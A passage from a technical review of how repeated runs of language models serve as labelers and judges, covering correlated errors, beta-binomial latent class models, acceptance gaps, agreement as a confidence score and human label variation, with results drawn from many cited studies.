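On the balanced VerifyBench items, ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 across the models and prompts, so ten runs were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Zhang and Martinez calculated ρ separately for correct and incorrect responses before combining the results. If they had mixed the two groups, an accurate model's runs would have seemed highly correlated merely because they consistently accepted correct responses and rejected incorrect ones.

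The difficulty ratings explained little of the correlation. Accounting for them removed less than 15% of the excess variance for four of the six models with usable results, partly because the models rated almost every item as easy.

These values come from one task and one set of sampling settings. Zhang and Martinez did not vary the temperature, and they don't claim that their figures apply to proprietary models. Recent proprietary models can be very repeatable, though. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 classified 774 reports by AI agents eight times each and gave the same verdict all eight times for 91.1% of them. The test didn't compare the verdicts with gold labels, so it can't show how many of the unanimous verdicts were wrong.

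### Two ways to estimate error rates without gold labels

A *latent class model* is a statistical model that treats each item's true label as hidden and estimates it from the runs. People use such models to estimate a classifier's error rates when they have no gold labels. In the response-judging task, the simplest version works like this:

1. A fraction of the responses, called the *prevalence*, is truly correct.
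2. The language model accepts an incorrect response with one fixed probability, the *false acceptance rate*, and rejects a correct response with another, the *false rejection rate*.
3. Given the true label, the ten runs are independent, so the number of acceptances follows a binomial distribution.
4. The software finds the prevalence and the two error rates that best explain how many items received 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10 acceptances.
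5. Bayes' theorem then gives each item a probability of being correct.

The problem is in the third step, which assumes that the language model is equally likely to accept every incorrect response. Suppose the false acceptance rate is 0.15 and the false rejection rate is 0.10. An incorrect response would then be accepted in all ten runs about six times in a billion, and a correct one 35% of the time. If correct and incorrect responses are equally common, the odds that a response accepted ten times is correct are about 60 million to one. The binomial model therefore treats nearly all repeated mistakes as correct judgments and underestimates the error rate.

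The *beta-binomial* model gives each item its own acceptance probability, drawn from a beta distribution (a distribution over values between 0 and 1) whose mean depends on the item's true label. Runs on the same item are independent only once that probability is fixed. An extra parameter, ρ, controls how widely the probabilities spread around their mean. With the same error rates and ρ = 0.5, an incorrect response receives ten acceptances 2.3% of the time and a correct one 74% of the time. The odds fall from 60 million to one to about 33 to one.

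The beta-binomial model has an extra parameter, so it needs more runs per item than the binomial model, which needs at least three. Four runs are not always enough to determine the beta-binomial parameters. Zhang and Martinez give a case in which a prevalence of 50% with ρ = 0.5 produces exactly the same distribution of counts as a prevalence of 25% with ρ = 0.71 and different error rates. Five runs are enough in almost every case.

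Seven models, three prompts and two sets of items make 42 settings. The binomial model's nominal 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate contained the value calculated from human labels in none of them. It also underestimated the total error rate in all 42. The beta-binomial model did much better on the balanced items than on the hard ones:

| Coverage of nominal 95% intervals | Balanced items | Hard items |
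|---|---|---|
| Binomial, false acceptance rate | 0% | 0% |
| Beta-binomial, false acceptance rate | 90% | 57% |
| Beta-binomial, false rejection rate | 100% | 67% |

Most of the failures on the hard items came from the prompt without a reference answer. In seven settings, the models accepted incorrect responses at least as often as correct ones. The beta-binomial model assumes this does not happen, and its intervals missed both error rates in all seven. The other four misses, two on each set of items, were all for the false acceptance rate of the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, which could barely separate correct from incorrect responses.

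The beta-binomial model also performs poorly when ρ is very high. In simulations with ρ = 0.9, its intervals for the total error rate had coverage of 37% with five runs, 36% with ten and 39% with twenty, so doubling the runs didn't help. These figures aren't comparable with the benchmark ones because Zhang and Martinez calculated the simulated intervals by a cruder method.

Unlike the per-item intervals for one message, these intervals concern error rates and prevalence across a set of items. The failure in 42 of 42 settings shows what happens when someone treats repeated runs as independent evidence about the truth. It is not evidence that a Wilson interval misses the model's label probability.

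### The acceptance gap

Whether the runs can recover the true labels depends mainly on the *acceptance gap*, J, which is the model's acceptance rate on correct responses minus its acceptance rate on incorrect ones. A model that accepts 85% of correct responses and 20% of incorrect ones has a gap of 0.65. At a gap of zero, the model's verdicts don't separate correct responses from incorrect ones, and below zero, acceptance is evidence that a response is wrong. In the benchmark, the gap had a rank correlation of 0.96 with how well the latent class model recovered the true labels. Zhang and Martinez report that classification of single responses becomes markedly worse below a gap of about 0.5 and unreliable below about 0.2.

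Repeated runs alone can't show whether the gap is negative. A model that is usually right about a set in which 30% of responses are correct can produce the same counts as a model that is usually wrong about a set in which 70% are correct. The latent class model rules out the second case by assuming a positive gap, so it ranks the items backwards if the gap is negative.

Gold labels for a small sample can settle this, but they help much more with prevalence than with single items. Zhang and Martinez simulated 500 items with ten runs each, a true prevalence of 30% and ρ = 0.5, and then revealed the gold labels of 50 randomly chosen items. The errors in this table are root mean squared errors in the estimated prevalence:

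| Acceptance gap | Error, runs only | Error, runs and 50 gold labels | Error, 50 gold labels only | AUROC, runs only | AUROC, runs and 50 gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.083 | 0.037 | 0.068 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 0.20 | 0.318 | 0.064 | 0.065 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| −0.30 | 0.375 | 0.059 | 0.063 | 0.27 | 0.72 |

At a gap of 0.20, the gold labels cut the error in prevalence by four fifths but did not improve the ranking, because the ranking depends only on how many times the model accepted each item. Gold labels can show that nine acceptances mean a 60% chance of being correct instead of 90%, but an item with nine acceptances still ranks above one with eight, and two items with nine each still tie. When the gap is negative, the labels do improve the ranking, because they show that the order should be reversed.

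The 5,000 runs also barely improved the prevalence estimate at the two smaller gaps, where fifty gold labels alone did nearly as well as the labels and runs together. With a weak labeler, money for more runs would be better spent on gold labels to estimate prevalence, or on a better model or prompt to label single items.

### Errors that every run repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error *self-consistent* when a model gives the same wrong answer at T = 0 and in 15 further samples at T = 0.5. They counted these errors in nine Qwen and Llama models of different sizes on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Repeated sampling at that temperature therefore missed a larger share of the larger models' errors. A higher temperature would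 expose some of these errors, but a wrong one-token label would still get the most votes.

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reports that reasoning makes errors rarer but more repetitive. Two Qwen3 models answered the same questions eight times in each mode, with reasoning on and off, so each model's weights were the same in both modes. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, the chance that two wrong answers to the same question matched rose from 0.59–0.65 without reasoning to 0.74–0.77 with it. Across all five benchmarks, fewer than half the runs were right on an average of 37% of questions without reasoning and 14% with it.

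Althoubi tried seven ways of giving more weight to the votes of runs that seemed more confident, on eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations significantly beat a plain majority vote.

A second model can sometimes catch an error that the first always repeats. Tan and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. But these were open-ended questions with many possible wrong answers. When there are only a few labels, two models that are both wrong will give the same wrong answer much more often.

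*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the effective-number formula to nine models from seven families. Each model labeled 1,000 pairs of sentences according to whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 independent votes. All nine models agreed on 319 pairs, and 9.1% of those labels were wrong. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.5 left the effective number at 2.2.

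Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, which probably raised both the error rate and the correlation. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports a lower average correlation of 0.21 among ten models judging answers, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Even these panels did better than ten runs of one model did in the VerifyBench test, although the tasks differ too much for a precise comparison.

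### When voting does help

Majority voting works well when a model's mistakes are scattered over items instead of concentrated on a few. In an earlier version of their paper, Zhang and Martinez simulated independent runs with a false positive rate of 15% and a false negative rate of 10%. The correlation between the estimated and true labels rose from 0.575 with one run per item to 0.915 with a majority vote over five.

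The beta-binomial model shows how quickly this benefit shrinks as the correlation rises. For items on which a single run is wrong 15% of the time on average, the error rates are:

| ρ | One run | Majority of five | Majority of unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 2.7% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 15% | 8.4% | 4.6% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 13.0% | 12.1% |
| 0.8 | 15% | 14.7% | 14.7% |

Five runs would remove about an eighth of the errors at the lowest correlation that Zhang and Martinez measured on the balanced items, and nearly half at a correlation of 0.2. A pilot with gold labels and five or more runs per item can show which case applies.

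Voting can also make labels more stable without making them more accurate. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each choose the better of two responses to 29 questions, 50 times per question at T = 1. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority, and a majority vote needed 11 runs to match the 50-run verdict 95% of the time. Part of the variation came from showing the responses in random order, since GPT-4o-mini tended to favor the one shown first. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) reports that voting over ten rewordings of a prompt raised the average agreement score to 0.95, but warns that the labels aren't necessarily more correct. Stable labels make an analysis easier to reproduce, even if they are wrong.

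On difficult questions, a small gain in average accuracy can hide losses on many items. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, ran two small models 64 times at T = 0.7 on 198 graduate-level science questions with four options. Voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama 3 8B, but it lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% and 65.7% of the questions, respectively. Those percentages overstate the harm, because a question counts as a loss even when voting only reduces a 5% chance of a right answer to almost zero.

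When recent models label text, voting over repeated runs may improve accuracy too little to notice. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a study of legal documents, voting over three calls with a fixed prompt changed the accuracy of four models by between −0.40 and +0.41 percentage points and cost three times as much as a single call.

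## How well agreement between runs predicts correct labels

The size of the majority across repeated runs might show which labels are likely to be wrong, even when voting over those runs doesn't make the labels more accurate. It predicts errors fairly well in some studies and barely better than chance in others.

### How to test a confidence score

The test needs gold labels for a random sample of the items. The people who assign them should not see the model's labels first, because that could sway their judgment. The steps are:

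1. Run every item in the sample the same number of times at the same settings.
2. Take the majority label as the model's answer and the majority share as its confidence score.
3. Mark each majority label right or wrong against the gold label.
4. Calculate AUROC for ranking, and ECE and the Brier score for calibration.
5. Group the items by majority share, and report the number of items and the accuracy in each group.

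Accuracy is worth reporting separately for each level of majority share, because AUROC doesn't show it. If 95% of the items have a majority share of 1.0, whether the labels are usable depends largely on the accuracy of that group.

A useful baseline is to give every label a confidence of 1.0, which takes only one run per item. Its AUROC is 0.5, and its ECE and Brier score both equal the model's error rate. Repeated runs need to improve on these figures by enough to justify the extra computation.

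### Ten runs on five classification tasks

Cook and Song tested repeated sampling on text classification with eleven open-weight models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. The five datasets had 3 to 151 labels each. The models judged whether evidence supported a claim, rated the sentiment of film reviews, sorted newsgroup posts by topic, and identified what people wanted from a bank or a virtual assistant. Each model labeled each text ten times at a temperature of 0.5, without reasoning first.

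They compared the majority share with three other kinds of confidence score:

- *Token probabilities.* The software adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each permitted label, then converts the totals into probabilities that add up to one. The largest is the confidence.
- *P(True).* The model sees its own answer and has to reply "True" or "False". The confidence is the probability it gives to "True".
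- *Stated confidence.* The model writes a percentage, or a phrase such as "very confident", next to its label.

These are the averages for nine of the models, without the two small Llama models:

| Confidence score | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 for every label (one run) | 0.724 | 0.500 | 0.276 | 0.276 |
| Majority share of ten runs | 0.724 | 0.569 | 0.254 | 0.255 |
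| Stated percentage, after the label | 0.722 | 0.658 | 0.212 | 0.231 |
| Stated phrase, after the label | 0.723 | 0.636 | 0.150 | 0.202 |
| P(True) | 0.724 | 0.741 | 0.227 | 0.235 |
| Token probabilities | 0.723 | 0.764 | 0.223 | 0.232 |

Ten runs were only slightly better than the baseline, and the majority vote left accuracy unchanged. Across all the variants Cook and Song tried, AUROC was 0.59 to 0.66 for stated confidence and about 0.74 to 0.77 for methods that use token probabilities.

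The stated phrases had the best calibration but a fairly low AUROC. AUROC matters more when choosing a method, because a small set of gold labels is often enough to correct the calibration.

Token probabilities can also take less computation than ten runs. Cook and Song got the same AUROC of 0.764 by scoring only the tokens at which the permitted labels diverge, which cut the number of decoding steps by 88–96% on the three largest label sets. Replacing the labels with single letters takes even less computation, and the AUROC stayed close at 0.758, but accuracy fell to 0.667.

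The AUROC for repeated runs varied a lot between models. It was 0.673 and 0.659 for two Qwen 3.5 models, and below 0.59 for the other seven models in the average. Gemma 4 31B, the most accurate model, had the lowest AUROC, at 0.515.

### Why most labels tie at 100%

With two labels and ten valid runs, the majority share can take only six values. The larger problem is probably that it was 1.0 for nearly all the items in Cook and Song's test.

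Their averages support this. If a model is overconfident at every level of agreement, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. Averaged over the nine models, this gives 0.724 + 0.254 = 0.978, and for Gemma 4 31B it gives 0.997. Gemma's ten runs must have agreed on almost every text, including most of the roughly one-fifth that it labeled wrongly.

When the score is effectively either "unanimous" or "not unanimous", AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the fraction of wrong labels with any disagreement and the fraction of right labels with any disagreement. Suppose a model labels 1,000 texts and gets 276 wrong. If its runs disagree on 16% of the wrong labels and 2% of the right ones, the AUROC is 0.5 + (0.16 − 0.02)/2 = 0.57, about what Cook and Song found. The runs would disagree on 44 of the wrong labels and 14 of the right ones. Of the 942 unanimous labels, 25%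 would be wrong, compared with 28% of all the labels.

Token probabilities avoid these ties because they can distinguish 0.99 from 0.999. Suppose there are two possible one-token labels, and at T = 1 a model gives a wrong label a probability of 0.99 on one text and a right label 0.999 on another. Its token probabilities rank the two texts correctly every time. In ten runs at T = 1, the wrong label is unanimous 90% of the time and the right one 99% of the time, so they usually tie. With ties counted as half, the chance of ranking them correctly depends on the temperature:

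| Temperature for all ten runs | Chance of ranking the two texts correctly |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.69 |

A temperature of 0.5 may therefore have been a poor choice for models that give most of their labels extreme probabilities. Cook and Song chose it because earlier research had found it best for sampling-based uncertainty estimates. They tried no other temperature or number of runs, and they suggest that trying others could improve calibration. A temperature of 2 may produce too many invalid answers, but they could easily have compared 0.5 with 1.

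Small differences between high probabilities carry information. In *Out of the Black Box*, Chen, Didisheim and Somoza (2026) had GPT-4o classify 100,000 news items as good or bad for a company's share price, and used the share's return that day as the gold label. Accuracy was about 51% for the fifth of items with the least decisive token probabilities and 64.7% for the fifth with the most decisive. Most of the probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and they argue that even the difference between 0.990 and 0.999 is useful for ranking. Share prices also move for reasons unrelated to the news item, so selecting items by any confidence score could not have given very high accuracy here.

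Chen and colleagues argue against repeated queries, which they describe as costly, noisy and sensitive to the temperature. They also found problems with stated confidence. GPT-4o gave a confidence of exactly 0.8 in more than 35% of cases. They then ran 500 uncertain news items 100 times each. For the same item, the model's stated confidence was 0.034 higher on average when it had happened to draw the label "positive". Its stated confidence therefore depended partly on the label it had just written.

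In Cook and Song's test, agreement between ten runs predicted correct labels less well than token probabilities did, mainly because ten runs measure nearly the same thing much more coarsely. That explanation doesn't apply to models that reason before answering. Cook and Song left reasoning out because of its cost, so their results can't show which method is best for the many newer models that always reason.

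### Studies in which disagreement was more informative

Pangakis and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Annotation with Generative AI Requires Validation*, used agreement between runs to find doubtful labels. They labeled each text at least seven times at T = 0.6 and called the share of runs that gave the most common label a "consistency score". All runs agreed on 85.1% of the texts, and accuracy was 19.4 percentage points higher on these than on the rest. *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (2024) gives the same figures, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

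Only 14.9% of the texts lacked a unanimous label. If the 19.4-point gap applies to all the texts pooled together, the unanimous labels were only 0.149 × 19.4 = 2.9 points more accurate than the full set. Using unanimity to predict which labels were correct would give an AUROC of about 0.57 if the unanimous labels were right 80% of the time, and about 0.67 if they were right 95% of the time. The lower figure is no better than Cook and Song's average.

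Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, report a much stronger relationship. They gave 130 prompts to four models from OpenAI and Anthropic, five times each at T = 0.7, and used the entropy of the answers as the uncertainty score. The AUROC was 0.64 for GPT-4o and between 0.75 and 0.80 for the other three. The error rates at each level of agreement are easier to interpret:

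| Five runs | Majority answers | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agreed | 421 | 40 | 9.5% |
| Any disagreement | 99 | 61 | 61.6% |

In Arana and colleagues' test, disagreement picked out 61 of the 101 errors, or 60%, compared with perhaps 16% in Cook and Song's. But the prompts covered three very different tasks, with 50 school mathematics problems, 50 multiple-choice questions and 30 requests for output that followed a rule, such as a sentence without digits. On the rule-following prompts, a program marked each output as a pass or a fail, and they measured disagreement between those marks. The AUROC was 0.963 on these prompts, 0.680 on the mathematics problems and 0.656 on the multiple-choice questions.

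Of the three tasks, multiple choice is the most like labeling, because the model picks from a fixed list. Its AUROC of 0.656 is within the range of the individual models that Cook and Song tested. The rule-following prompts, which account for 30 of the 101 errors, raised the overall result. Given their AUROC of 0.963, only about two of those 30 errors could have been unanimous. That means about 38 of the 71 errors on the other two tasks were unanimous, so comparing five runs missed more than half of the errors on those tasks.

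### Votes on police records

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, classified incident logs from a British police force to find out how often they mentioned mental ill health, substance misuse, alcohol dependence or homelessness. For privacy, they used a small Llama model on a secure local machine, after training it on examples from GPT-4o-mini. The model rated the evidence for each problem as none, weak, moderate or strong, five times per segment of text at T = 0.7.

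The model was rarely consistent about the difference between weak and moderate evidence, so Relins and Birks sorted the votes into three groups. "No evidence" required at least three votes for none and fewer than two for strong. "Strong evidence" required at least three votes for strong and fewer than two for none. Everything else was "uncertain". They then reviewed 250 segments and recorded how often they agreed with the group:

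| Group | Mental ill health | Substance misuse | Alcohol dependence | Homelessness | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 126 of 131 | 165 of 166 | 169 of 170 | 171 of 171 | 99% |
| Strong evidence | 57 of 57 | 16 of 34 | 25 of 26 | 29 of 29 | 87% |
| Uncertain | 9 of 62 | 11 of 50 | 27 of 54 | 5 of 50 | 24% |

Votes for "no evidence" predicted the correct label very well, and so did votes for "strong evidence", except for substance misuse, where the reviewers rejected more than half of the "strong" classifications. The model often treated a single instance of drug use as a long-term problem, or confused drugs with alcohol. These misreadings were consistent, so most of the runs made the same mistake. Accuracy at a high majority share can therefore differ considerably between labels, and it is worth calculating it separately for each label as well as for each level of agreement.

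For the uncertain group, the reviewers judged whether "uncertain" was the right description, and the group includes segments that all five runs rated as weak, so the 24% figure is not the accuracy of contested labels. The reviewers checked each segment against the model's classification, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. They deliberately chose many segments with strong or uncertain votes, so the percentages don't describe the full set of logs.

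### Counting grades or comparing reasons

When a model explains its labels, one can measure how much the explanations differ between runs, as well as how much the labels do. *How Uncertain Is the Grade?* (Li, Filippov and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on the grading of student work. Fourteen models graded answers to 14 questions, five times per answer, in subjects from essay writing to chemistry. Four uncertainty scores used only the grades, and ten used the similarity of the explanations.

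Scores based on grades did better on average than scores based on written reasons. Entropy had an average rank of 4.71 out of 14 for AUROC, followed by the majority share at 4.82, the margin at 5.20 and the number of different grades at 5.86. The best score based on written reasons had an average rank of 6.97. Entropy may lead slightly because it breaks ties. With four possible grades and five runs, entropy can take six values and the majority share only four. For example, entropy separates a 3–2 split from a 3–1–1 split, which have the same majority share.

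Average ranks show which score to prefer but not whether any of them is good enough to use. The order also changed with the model. On two public datasets, scores based on grades were better for the weakest model, StableLM 2, while scores based on written reasons were better for the strongest, Gemini 3 Flash. Li and colleagues think this is because Gemini's reasons were clearer and more informative. Ties could also contribute, since a strong model may return the same grade in all five runs while its reasons still vary.

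### What separates good results from poor ones

Some of the differences between the studies come from their settings. Suppose a model chooses between two one-token labels and gives one of them a probability of 0.9 at T = 1. Ten runs at T = 0.5, the setting Cook and Song used, would contain at least one disagreement 12% of the time. Five runs at T = 0.7, the setting that Arana and colleagues and Relins and Birks used, would contain at least one 19% of the time.

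The police model also quoted evidence and wrote a short justification before giving a rating, and two of the three prompting methods in the grading study asked for reasoning. If a model reaches the right label through fragile reasoning, some runs will reach a different label and reveal that fragility.

The share of errors that every run repeats matters at least as much. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026), a study of seven models labeling tweets, reports a median kappa of 0.91 between repeated runs of the same prompt but only 0.54 between a model's labels and the human majority. Because the runs agreed so closely, they must have disagreed little on most of the labels that differed from the human majority. Changing the design of the task lowered the kappa between a model's own labels to 0.76, so varying the task revealed more instability than repeating the prompt did.

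More runs don't necessarily help with such errors. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, drew 50 samples per case on difficult science questions and competition mathematics. In one set of results for the science questions, agreement was high in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. Fifty samples give a much finer score than ten, so a coarse score can't explain that result.

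Agreement seems to work best when a model is usually right and makes only occasional slips. It works badly when the model gives nearly every label an extreme probability, or when it misunderstands a category in the same way each time. Nobody can tell from the runs alone which situation applies. In the grading study, the ranking of the scores varied more between questions than between models or prompts, which is a reason to check agreement against gold labels again for each new task.

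### Combining ten different questions

If ten identical prompts do poorly because they give too many ties, ten different prompts might do better. Sun, Sun and Geng (2026) tested this in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, using yes-or-no tasks and 25 usable model-dataset combinations from nine models and three datasets. They ran everything at T = 0, so all the variation came from the prompts.

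Sun and colleagues first asked the model to state its confidence in a single call. This produced a median of only six distinct confidence levels, the same number that ten runs with two labels can produce. A median of 58% of the items shared the most common level. They then asked ten questions about each item and combined the answers with logistic regression, a statistical model that uses gold labels to set the weight of each answer. In one version the questions were paraphrases of the original prompt, and in the other they were sub-questions, such as whether two sentences used the same words.

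The sub-questions raised the median number of levels from 6 to 228 and cut the largest tie from 58% of the items to 3%. But they improved the ranking over a single stated confidence in only 4 of the 25 combinations, and the paraphrases improved it in only 9. Ranking was measured by how well the scores separated "yes" items from "no" items, which is related to AUROC for correct labels but not the same. With Llama 3.1 8B, a weak model, the paraphrases raised this measure from 0.799 to 0.952 on one dataset, where 1 is perfect. With GPT-4.1-mini, the sub-questions lowered it from 0.953 to 0.667 on another.

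A finer score is therefore not always better. Asking the models to state their confidence to three decimal places made the ranking worse in all six combinations that Sun and colleagues tried. Similarly, with repeated runs, adding a little random noise to each majority share would remove every tie but leave the AUROC unchanged on average, because a random order gets half of the tied pairs right.

The ten answers also need to be combined carefully. On the dataset where Llama improved, a plain average of the paraphrased answers scored 0.587 across the models, compared with 0.945 for the learned weights. Random guessing would score at least 0.62. Rewordings of the same question shouldn't produce answers that conflict this badly, so some of them may have reversed which answer counted as "yes". When pooling labels from reworded prompts, it helps to check each wording against a few gold labels first.

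### Intervals from several temperatures

None of these studies built a confidence interval for each item from runs at several temperatures and then tested the intervals against gold labels. Such a test could show whether items with wider intervals are mislabeled more often, or how often the correct label is among those that remain plausible after the runs. The formulas and studies above partly answer both questions.

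For a fixed number of valid runs, the width of a Wilson interval depends only on the label's share. With two labels, the width shrinks as the majority share rises from 0.5 to 1.0, so ranking items by width gives the same AUROC as ranking them by majority share. With more than two labels, width can predict correctness less well than majority share, because a majority share of 0.3 in ten runs gives an interval 0.50 wide, the same as a share of 0.7, although the runs agree far less.

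The lower limit of the interval is a better score than its width. It rises with both the majority share and the number of valid runs, so ten unanimous runs score higher than five. If every item has the same number of valid runs, the lower limit ranks items in the same order as the majority share, so using the interval does not improve error prediction.

Varying the temperature could change the ranking, but not always for the better. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999, ten runs at T = 2 had a 0.69 chance of ranking the two texts correctly. Making five of those runs at T = 0.5 instead would lower the chance to 0.62, because runs at the lower temperature almost always agree. Mixing would still be better than making all ten runs at T = 0.5.

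Cecere and colleagues ran the closest experiments, in which mixing temperatures raised the AUROC of an entropy score by only 0.016 on open-ended questions. This result doesn't show what would happen with a fixed list of labels.

With the prompts Arana and colleagues used, all five runs gave the same wrong answer in 40 of the 520 cases. If every answer seen in the runs were counted as a plausible label, the plausible labels would therefore have included the correct one at most 92% of the time.

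A direct test would give each item the same number of runs under both schemes, for example twelve at T = 1 versus three at each of four temperatures, and compare the AUROCs on the same gold labels. With 1,000 items, 200 of them wrongly labeled, the margin of error on an AUROC of 0.74 is about ±0.04. Detecting a difference as small as the 0.016 for open-ended questions would probably take several thousand items.

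## Items on which human annotators disagree

Judging agreement between runs by a single gold label rewards certainty about messages on which annotators disagree. For example, a customer writes to the phone company: "My bill has doubled this month. Can someone explain?" Three annotators label the message "complaint" and two label it "question", so the gold label is "complaint". If a model's runs split six to four in favor of "complaint", they match the annotators well, but a confidence of 0.6 in the gold label has a Brier score of 0.16, while a confidence of 1.0 would have a perfect score of 0.

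Researchers call differences between annotators' labels *human label variation*, and carelessness explains only some of it. Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023), in *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, collected 1,415 explanations from annotators who had judged whether one sentence implied or contradicted another. The explanations confirmed that people can interpret the same sentences in systematically different ways. Some people also chose the same label for different reasons. Annotators also make mistakes, and Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025), in *Evade*, point out that these are hard to separate from legitimate variation when several labels are valid.

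Many apparent model errors occur on items that people label differently. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) labeled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and had 13 models label the same texts. In the seven studies on which the three researchers agreed most, the models matched one researcher's label on about 89% of texts when the other two agreed, but on only 66% when they didn't.

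### Ambiguous items, divided people and varying runs

An item is ambiguous if its text supports more than one reading. For example, "It stopped again" could refer to a phone or to a monthly payment. People can also disagree about a clear text because they draw the line between categories in different places, as they often do when judging whether a joke is offensive. Unlike human disagreement, variation between a model's runs comes from the software drawing tokens at random.

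Disagreement among a model's runs can occur without disagreement among human annotators, and the reverse is also possible. If a model gives "complaint" a probability of 0.99, its runs will nearly always agree, even on a message that splits people three to two. Its runs may also split on a message that every employee would understand, because the model doesn't recognize a product name.

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports that ambiguity can make a model look too certain. Gemma 3 12B had lower uncertainty scores on ambiguous questions than on questions it answered wrongly. When a model interprets a question the same way each time, its answers are consistent even if the question is ambiguous. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) therefore proposes estimating ambiguity from the plausible readings of the input, without generating answers.

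### Measuring the distance between people and runs

*Jensen-Shannon divergence* (JSD) compares two label distributions. Let p be the annotators' shares, q the model's, and m the average of the two for each label k:

JSD = ½ Σ pₖ log₂(pₖ/mₖ) + ½ Σ qₖ log₂(qₖ/mₖ)

Labels with a share of zero add nothing to their sum. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no label in common. For the message that split the annotators three to two, it works out as follows:

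| Model's shares (complaint, question) | JSD | Entropy (annotators: 0.971) | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0 | 0.971 | Same |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 0.008 | 0.881 | Same |
| 0.4, 0.6 | 0.029 | 0.971 | Different |
| 1.0, 0 | 0.236 | 0 | Same |

A model that always answers "complaint" has the right majority label but the worst divergence. If a model reverses the annotators' split, its entropy is exactly right even though its majority label is wrong. A comparison with people should therefore report divergence, entropy and the majority label separately.

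The annotators' shares are estimates from very few people. When three of five annotators choose a label, the Wilson interval for its share is 0.23 to 0.88. If 60% of all possible annotators would say "complaint" and a model's shares matched exactly, at 0.6 and 0.4, the model's average JSD would still be about 0.05 against a random group of five annotators and about 0.09 against a group of three.

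### Forty runs at four temperatures

The closest example of using several temperatures to reproduce human disagreement is the work of Inoshita and colleagues, who pooled emotion labels from ten runs at each of four temperatures. Their four models labeled 2,000 Reddit comments and rated 2,000 sentences on numerical scales, giving 640,000 responses in total. The divergence and entropy results cover only the Reddit comments, each of which had three to five annotators.

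The models worked without examples ("zero-shot"). For comparison, Inoshita and colleagues included RoBERTa, a much smaller model trained on labeled comments from the same collection. The last three columns give the rank correlation between each model's entropy and the annotators' entropy.

| Model | JSD, T = 0 | JSD, T = 1 | JSD, all 40 runs | Entropy correlation, T = 0 | T = 1 | All 40 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
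| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.575 | 0.554 | 0.558 | 0.216 | 0.209 | 0.228 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.624 | 0.576 | 0.587 | 0.146 | 0.207 | 0.204 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.636 | 0.568 | 0.584 | 0.161 | 0.203 | 0.219 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.547 | 0.454 | 0.453 | 0.114 | 0.210 | 0.235 |
| RoBERTa (no sampling) | | | 0.299 | | | 0.471 |

These divergences are large. For comparison, the JSD would be 0.46 if three annotators chose three different emotions and a model always returned one of them. The correlations of 0.20 to 0.24 are also too weak to justify using the entropy of the runs as a measure of human disagreement on a single comment.

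A higher temperature brought every model's distribution closer to the annotators'. The entropy correlation hardly changed for GPT-5.4-mini, but for Qwen3-8B it rose from 0.114 at T = 0 to 0.209 at T = 0.3 and then leveled off.

Pooling the temperatures helped very little. Ten runs at T = 1 had a lower divergence than all 40 pooled runs for three of the models, and nearly the same divergence for Qwen3-8B. The pooled runs had a slightly higher entropy correlation for three models, by at most 0.025, but pooling used four times as many runs, and 40 runs at T = 1 might have done just as well.

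Entropy in this study also reflects multiple labels within a single run, as well as variation between runs, because the prompt told the models to select every emotion that applied. If a model returns both "anger" and "annoyance" in all ten runs, its entropy is 1 bit even though the runs agree completely. This helps to explain how entropy could track human disagreement even at T = 0.

The choice of comments probably inflates the correlations, because including more extreme cases usually raises a correlation. Annotators agreed fully on a quarter of the 2,000 comments, and no two annotators chose the same label for another quarter. In the whole collection, those groups make up 13.6% and 6.3%.

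Much of the divergence is unrelated to disagreement between people. On comments where all annotators agreed, the zero-shot models had a JSD of 0.31 to 0.56, compared with 0.10 for RoBERTa. GPT-5.4-mini returned "disapproval" 18 percentage points more often than people did, and Llama 27 points more often. Qwen3-8B tended to return "neutral", and Inoshita and colleagues attribute its low divergence to this caution, which avoids large errors. All the models matched people best on emotions with telltale words, such as gratitude, and did poorly on those that depend on context, such as realization.

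RoBERTa's lead may be somewhat exaggerated. If any of the 2,000 comments were in its training data, it had already seen their labels.

### Correcting the distributions

Inoshita and colleagues tried three ways of adjusting the pooled shares to match the annotators, fitting each on four fifths of the comments and testing it on the rest:

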